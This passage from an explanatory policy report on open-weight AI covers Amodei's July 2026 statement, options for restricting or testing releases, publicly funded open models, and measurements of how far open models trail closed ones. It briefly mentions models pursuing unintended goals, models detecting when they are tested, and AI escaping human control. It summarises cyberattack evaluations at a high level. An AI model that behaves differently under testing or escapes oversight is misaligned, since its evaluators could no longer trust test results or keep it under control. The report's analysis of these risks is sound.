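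If a thief posts a closed model's weights online, the effect is the same as a release. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them secret, one dangerous group gains access but the public does not. Theft is therefore a reason for developers to improve their security, and it weakens the case for restriction only where they don't.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Anthropic sells closed models and stands to gain from limits on open ones, so Dario Amodei's position attracted particular suspicion. He set it out in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, after declining to sign the open letter supporting open weights. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good.

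Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. He named the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat. This fear applies whether or not the models have open weights. He thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

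His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and no one can withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and says this has never been his goal.

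Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- Governments should stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Models improve with more computing power, and he believes China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.
- They should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their own chips would allow.
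- They should require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones from startups and universities.

Only the testing requirement would apply directly to open weights. Amodei wanted tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce that risk. He mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising method.

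He doubted the open letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and biology was his main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Defenders with the same model could still lose, because it cannot shorten the time needed for trials and manufacturing. This is a good reason to doubt that openness generally favours defence, though it does not establish that any current model can help someone make such a weapon. Tests before release can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

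Amodei's views have critics on both sides. Axios reported that before he published the statement, Anthropic's absence from the open letter had led some people to accuse the company of using safety to defend its business. They included David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that the company frightens the government into making rules that suit it. Before this dispute, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur whom CSET quoted, had accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the dangers to avoid competing with open source.

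Seger and colleagues also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage, and Amodei's three measures would all probably help Anthropic commercially. But he rejects the ban that would help it most directly, and researchers without closed models to sell have reached similar views about testing. The conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic design the tests, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

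*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei proposed in an earlier essay depend on keeping model weights away from attackers, and so fail once anyone can download a model of similar strength.

### Private, tested or delayed

Arguments for restriction often combine three policies with different consequences. Developers could keep the weights of all the strongest models private, release them only after the models pass tests, or release them after a delay. In the Hear This Idea interview *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger said that the vast majority of people accept that some model may one day be too dangerous to release. They disagree about when that will happen and which abilities would make a model too dangerous.

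*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers and rules out open weights for the highest, while the lower two are meant to preserve the benefits of openness. According to Stanford HAI, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, also recommended against open release of the most capable models. Keeping the weights of all such models private avoids having to judge each one's safety, which helps when tests are poor. But it gives the companies that hold the weights a lasting advantage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

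A permanent restriction also becomes harder to enforce. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the most advanced models at any moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous virus. Reaching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even though training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that training an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022.

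Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, concludes that a government trying to block such an ability forever would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such limits block useful applications along with harmful ones.

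Amodei's statement supports testing the most capable models before release, as does Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, such models, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Weaker models would be exempt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also wants outside testing before release, so the heads of the three leading developers of closed models broadly agree.

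Open weights need a stricter test than closed ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing. Officials can reverse the deployment of a closed model, but they can't recall open weights, so they have to make the right decision before release. Zhipu and Concordia AI say testers should measure what a skilled team could get the model to do after fine-tuning it, instead of how it behaves as released. An ability that is acceptable behind an API may therefore be too dangerous to release as open weights. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good result is less reassuring.

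Few developers of open-weight models meet such standards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of models released between 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four of the paper's recommended practices for only one family, and none of them for most. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities before publishing it, but under its own rules and without outside oversight. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

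That sequence shows why Amodei thinks testing would have to be global. A country can bar a model from its market, but a criminal there can still download the weights from abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would seek American approval, and notes that China prefers a global organisation open to all countries. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because cooperating is also in China's interest. Zhipu's framework and DeepSeek's new policy suggest that some Chinese developers accept the need for tests, but neither company is accountable to an outside examiner.

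Testing could also become a ban in practice. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, expects government review to move much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would reduce this risk. Tech Policy Press argues that the government should test open-weight models anyway, though it acknowledges that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models.

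Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. In that time, hospitals and power companies can strengthen their computer systems, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

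This policy only delays the spread of the ability, so it doesn't require permanent control over who has AI. But the delay achieves little unless people use it to prepare, and one developer holding back a model doesn't help if another releases a similar one first. Toner also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

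The lag between closed and open models may also be too short for the slowest defences. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came only 64 days after a closed model had reached the same level. Software companies can fix many flaws in two months, but no country can develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in that time.

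## The case for fully open models paid for by public and charitable money

Supporters of open weights and supporters of restriction mostly assume that companies will build the leading models. A third group objects to this. Its members think a company that releases only weights gives the public too little, because the company still decides what goes into the model and whether to make another. They want developers to publish data and code as well. Few companies will do this, so they want governments and charities to pay for the work.

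### What companies keep when they release weights

The best-known argument of this kind is *Open (For Business)* by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), which Nature published in revised form in 2024. Whittaker heads the non-profit foundation behind the messaging app Signal, West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University, so none of them had a model to sell. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders study, reuse and audit AI, but dispute that openness also spreads power, because a developer needs several resources that a release does not include.

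Published weights don't come with computing power, and even non-commercial teams usually rent chips from large technology companies. Running a model for millions of people also takes chips, so a small organisation with free weights may still be unable to offer a competing service. Good datasets are expensive because people have to select, clean and document the material. Volunteers who improve an open model do unpaid work that its developer can use in products, so their work can benefit the company more than the public. A company can also set technical standards for the many others who build on its model.

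Whoever trains a model from scratch makes what Widder and colleagues call "editorial" decisions, such as which texts to include, and people who later fine-tune the model inherit them. Some of the loudest lobbying to exempt open source AI from the EU's AI Act came from the large companies that open AI was supposed to threaten, which made Widder and colleagues suspicious and prompted them to write the paper.

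Some parts of their argument have held up better than others. The claim that only a few large technology corporations can build models close to the best now looks too strong, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have done so and are far smaller than Google or Microsoft. Hokkaido University Hospital can run a Moonshot model on a single machine, but it had to buy the chips from Nvidia and had no say in how Moonshot trained the model.

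A Mozilla survey of developers supports the point about running models. Open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a real product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint, from 27% of developers, was the high cost of computing and infrastructure. But Mozilla blames the gap on poor tools, because even large companies with ample budgets have trouble getting open models into production. If that is right, better free software would help open models more than cheaper chips would.

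### What data and code add

An organisation with a model's weights can run and change the model, but often cannot find out why it gave a particular answer. The Open Source Initiative argued in September 2026 that such an organisation has only part of the freedom to study and modify the model. It considers the case for open weights already made and wants policymakers to look beyond them. It also says recent security incidents make it more important that users can verify what a model does. A day earlier, in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), it had backed calls for the United States to develop more open models.

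Licences are a poor guide to how much a developer has published. The Open Source Initiative says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it has approved, but that this does not make them open source AI. A developer can attach a generous licence to the weights and keep the rest secret, which helps explain why none of the sixteen releases Mozilla examined came with the required data information. Ai2 showed with Olmo that a full release is possible.

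Researchers have made good use of such releases. Yuan He, then at Oxford, led a study of Olmo which found that models handle logically equivalent facts differently depending on how often the people or things involved appear in the training data. The researchers could not have counted those appearances if the developer had kept the data private. Pythia, a set of models from 2023, has let others study how models memorise information and gain new abilities, because its developers trained several sizes by the same recipe and saved copies during training. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released a newer set for the same purpose, which *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes as five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights.

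An auditor with a model's training data can check whether it contains the questions in a test, or how often a false medical claim appears in it. But the auditor still has to run the model to find out how it will handle a new request. Widder and colleagues warned that even full code and documentation cannot tell anyone exactly how a model will perform in a given setting.

### The programmes and their budgets

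Several programmes already pay for fully open models, or for the computers and tools that such models need.

| Programme | Main funders | Money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMAI, led by Ai2 in the United States | National Science Foundation, Nvidia | $152 million over five years | Open language and image models; a computing cluster in use since May 2026 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Swiss federal universities and supercomputing centre | CHF 20 million and over 10 million GPU hours | Apertus, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights |
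| Current AI, an international non-profit | France, foundations, Google DeepMind, Salesforce | Over $400 million committed | A chatbot built on Apertus |
| AI Factories | European Union and member states | About €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, including supercomputers | Computing time and support for researchers and startups |
| Mozilla.ai | Mozilla | $30 million at its launch in 2023 | Tools for working with open models |

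The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an American agency that funds university research. When it announced the OMAI grant, it explained that powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories to build or study. NSF is paying $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project's computing cluster, outside Austin, runs on Nvidia's chips, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Nvidia is therefore both a donor to the project and a supplier that gains from it, much as Widder and colleagues would have predicted.

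Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists what the grant has helped produce. An 8-billion-weight version of Molmo 2, which interprets images and video, beat the earlier 72-billion-weight Molmo on key tests. Olmo Hybrid combines two designs for language models and in some cases needed about half as much training data as its predecessors. The cloud company Lambda says in *Open model, open metrics* that it supplied the machines that trained Olmo Hybrid, so not all of the computing came from the grant.

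Ai2 also makes an economic argument for publishing everything. It estimates that exploratory work, as opposed to training the final model, can take up 82% of a training effort. At that share, a developer with a $10 million budget would spend $8.2 million learning what works and $1.8 million on the final model. If the developer publishes the lessons and a second team can use all of them, that team could build a similar model for $1.8 million, and the two would spend $11.8 million in total instead of $20 million. The saving would be smaller in practice because the second team will want to try its own ideas. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research and applies only to some projects.

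Switzerland has spent much less cash. Its universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives the budget as CHF 20 million plus more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip used for one hour). At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the computing would have cost about $30 million to rent. The technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Apertus*, lists contributors from nine research institutions and a law firm. The project needed legal work because the team wanted to publish its data and comply with the law. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page, the developers removed personal information and respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training.

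Current AI began at a summit in Paris in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce also back it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the organization wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years and had only just started spending in July. Its head, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers do not expect a return: "They're not investors, they're funders." But Google DeepMind and Salesforce sell AI, so they may have other reasons to want a say in what a public alternative looks like.

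The EU's AI Factories are much bigger, but they mainly give European researchers and startups time on public supercomputers. A company that trains a model there can keep its weights private, so public money for computing produces open models only if the funder requires it. Mozilla has put in the least, and most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

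### Whether grants can pay for a leading model

When Ai2's chief executive Ali Farhadi resigned in March 2026, Bill Hilf, who chairs its board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. OMAI's grant comes to about $30 million a year. A company spending $2 billion a year on computing would use up the whole five-year grant in four weeks. Reflection, the American developer of open-weight models, raised $2 billion in a single funding round in October 2025.

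Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo. (Four months afterwards, Microsoft organised the open letter in favour of open weights.) People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that money had contributed to the departures. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions. The same people said the fund was replacing general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building general models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

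Peter Clark, who took over as interim chief executive, is more optimistic than Hilf. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published, he argued that Olmo and other projects show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". His claim is plausible for research methods, as Nature recently published an Ai2 technique that lets language models work directly on bytes, the basic units of computer text, instead of tokens. The claim is much less plausible for overall ability. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as Amazon's Ergo. Its developers call it competitive with other open models of its size, but Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive.

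Publishing everything also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Companies can combine Ai2's methods with their own secret ones, which Ai2 cannot use. A charity that accepts this can still do useful work, but it should not expect to keep a lead for long.

More money might narrow the gap. If Current AI reached its target, it would have $500 million a year, enough to develop roughly one leading model a year if it did nothing else. Public AI, a non-profit that hosts public models, has publicised a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", a leading developer that countries would assemble from existing national laboratories and companies. Such a developer would need steady income for many years because its models would soon be out of date.

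A publicly funded, fully open rival to the best closed models would also face the objection that a release cannot be undone. The objection would be stronger than it is for a company that releases only weights, because the published recipe would help others build a version that had never had safeguards. It is a weak objection to Apertus or Olmo, which are far less capable than models already in circulation. But a rival to the best closed models would need the same tests before release as a company's model.

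### Useful work away from the frontier

Public and charitable money probably does most good where companies see little profit and a moderately capable model is enough. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, which has almost no commercial market for AI. A broadcaster in the far north has built speech models for it anyway, and uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Publishing all the data would have defeated part of the project's purpose, so a funder that insisted on it might have ruled the project out.

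Apertus is also meant to serve small languages. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, although that does not guarantee that it uses each of them well. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the administration works in Italian, officials often have to translate confidential documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton's computing centre installed a translation tool based on Apertus, which keeps the documents on the canton's own systems. A company's open-weight model could have done that too, but with Apertus, Ticino can also find out what data the model was trained on, which matters only to some public bodies.

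Scientists are another natural group of users. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate over the next five to 50 years, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Ai2 will add the ocean to the model and release its training code. A few million dollars can make a difference in a field like this because no competitor is spending billions on the same problem.

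It is harder to find users for a public model than to find uses for it. Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but its developers can't tell from a download whether the model helped. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that they first got direct feedback from everyday use that month, a year after the launch, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant. OpenAI and Google can learn from people's use of their apps from the first day. People can also try Apertus through Public AI, whose computing partners include Amazon's cloud business and Intel. Widder and colleagues' point about distribution therefore applies even to a model that no technology company controls.

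### Public money and state control

A government that pays for a model may want to control it. It could press developers to favour its own version of history, or end a grant because a research team has published something unwelcome. Public funders do have political aims. NSF presented the OMAI grant as part of the White House's AI Action Plan, whose goals include leading open models that "enhance America's global AI dominance". EPFL and its partners describe Apertus as a step towards "sovereign AI infrastructure" that offers an alternative to commercial models. These aims concern competition and independence, not what a model answers, but the next government may have different aims.

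Advocates of public AI reply that funders can build in protections. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, they propose that governments invest in shared computing and open datasets, and attach conditions to the money, such as open licences and public oversight. Many contributors would share the main design decisions, affected communities would help choose which problems to work on, and the law would require independent audits. They also call for stronger competition law, because public money might otherwise enrich large private developers.

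Full openness offers two safeguards that a closed model built by a state would not. It protects fairly well against hidden interference, because if officials slanted the training data, outsiders could find the slanted texts, and a team with enough computing power could train a new version without them. It also means that if a government cancelled the programme, people could keep using and improving the models it had already released.

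Even when a model is fully open, its successor depends on the next grant. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the American government promised the money in July 2026, while overall federal funding for science was due to fall in 2027. Private funders can change their minds just as easily. Having several funders reduces the power of each, but it did not fully protect Ai2. Although the institute had money for all its 2026 programmes when its main backer reportedly changed course, it still lost leaders of both Olmo and Molmo.

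## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Publicly funded models such as Apertus are far behind the best closed models, but the strongest open-weight models from companies are only months behind. This delay, called the capability lag, is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

The lag matters to people worried about misuse because it largely determines how long defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer.

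The lag also affects how long a closed developer can charge a premium. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a widespread fear that customers will treat models as interchangeable if open ones stay close enough at a much lower price. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and can charge extra for it only until an open-weight model matches it. To cover the training cost, the premium has to bring in about $167 million a month if the lag is six months, and $500 million a month if it is two.

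### Calculating a lag

Raschka calculated lags from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to score as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.

The lag changes if it is counted to a different date. Moonshot had opened its API for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, which gives a lag of 52 days. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so open models were 93 days behind. The lag is also sensitive to small differences in score, because closed models' scores rise in jumps. If an open model scores one point more than a closed model, the calculation matches it to the next, newer one, which can take weeks off the lag.

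A lag in days doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the same formula to a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. The same lag means a bigger difference when closed models are improving quickly, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

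### The AI Security Institute's study

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the gap in detail, but only for cyberattacks. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

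AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Starting with access to the network, each model had to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not a leading model for cyberattacks.

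AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months based on these results. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls in a long attack lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

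The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI didn't run the open models on the developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

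AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. The study's most important limit is that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those advances.

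### Other estimates and why they differ

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

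CAISI calculated each model's overall ability with a statistical method designed for exams. In this method, each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and the model answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, or standard tests.

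Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many public benchmarks. For each day in the 2026 period, it counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

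Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Mozilla, it doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about seven. Open models would catch up within a year if both rates continued, but Epoch AI's averages show no sign that the lag is shrinking.

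These estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI's four-month estimate counts an open-weight model as caught up once its score is statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's. If it had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The lag also varies with the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of how well models understand photos of furniture assembly. In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, three months more than AISI later found on its cyber tasks.

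The amount of computing that testers allow can also change a result. Security researchers at Lyptus estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 5.7 months in cyber ability. But raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens let GPT-5.3-Codex handle tasks more than three times as long, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

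Probably the biggest reason is that open-weight models do worse on tests their developers have not seen. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models show the pattern:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | Public | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | Public | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
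| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | Private | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low. Estimates based mainly on public benchmarks, including Raschka's, are best read as minimums for unfamiliar work.

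### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

Before Kimi K3, American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot launched the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

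Moonshot itself was more modest, publishing benchmarks that generally put K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks and sacrificed wider ability. Mozilla, which favours open models, also found K3 clearly weaker in professional work such as reports and analysis, where Fable 5 led it by 92 points on an Elo scale. On the standard version of that scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, while Raschka's index put the gap at 95 days when K3's weights were released.

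A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found a much larger gap in cyberattack ability. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 cases, and K3 never did. The testers called these results preliminary because they could run only a few tests.

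GLM-5.3, released in August, closed much of this gap. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, an ability Anthropic had announced with Mythos Preview five months before. They work for Anthropic and so have an interest in how people see a rival's model, but Epoch AI reached a similar result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, counting back from October, but it was probably closer to five when GLM-5.3 was released. By October the leading closed models had reached 171.

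In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models in general ability by 64 days, less than Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) or DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 (130 days). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. A model with a short lag on an index can still be less useful than closed models. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing research reports. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

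### Why the lag is so short

Developers of open-weight models have much less computing power than the leading closed developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It considers three ways a developer with fewer chips could keep up: training on a stronger model's outputs, copying published ideas, and finding better methods of its own.

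In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, selects useful replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models made by Alibaba. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 62% on graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distillation therefore seems to transfer narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge.

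The outputs are also hard to use well. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that adding a stronger model's replies to the training data sometimes makes the new model worse, for reasons researchers must work out case by case. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

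How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is now a diplomatic dispute. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. After K3's launch, the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5 but gave the public no proof, according to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too short to train such a model. This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 entirely from Fable 5's outputs, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some of those outputs in the last stage of training or used outputs from older Claude models.

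On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

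Shared research also helps followers. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, in 2024, and several other developers produced similar models within months, some using several times less computing power. They already knew the idea could work. But closed developers can read published papers too, including those that accompany open-weight models. A follower that learns of a new method also has to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Meanwhile, the leaders keep improving.

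GLM-5.3 is good evidence that training methods are important. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion weights, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu credits all of the new model's gains to further training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. A developer can therefore make large gains in about two months without training a new base model. This doesn't show how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3, since Zhipu could have used other models' outputs to prepare the training tasks or to train GLM-5.2.

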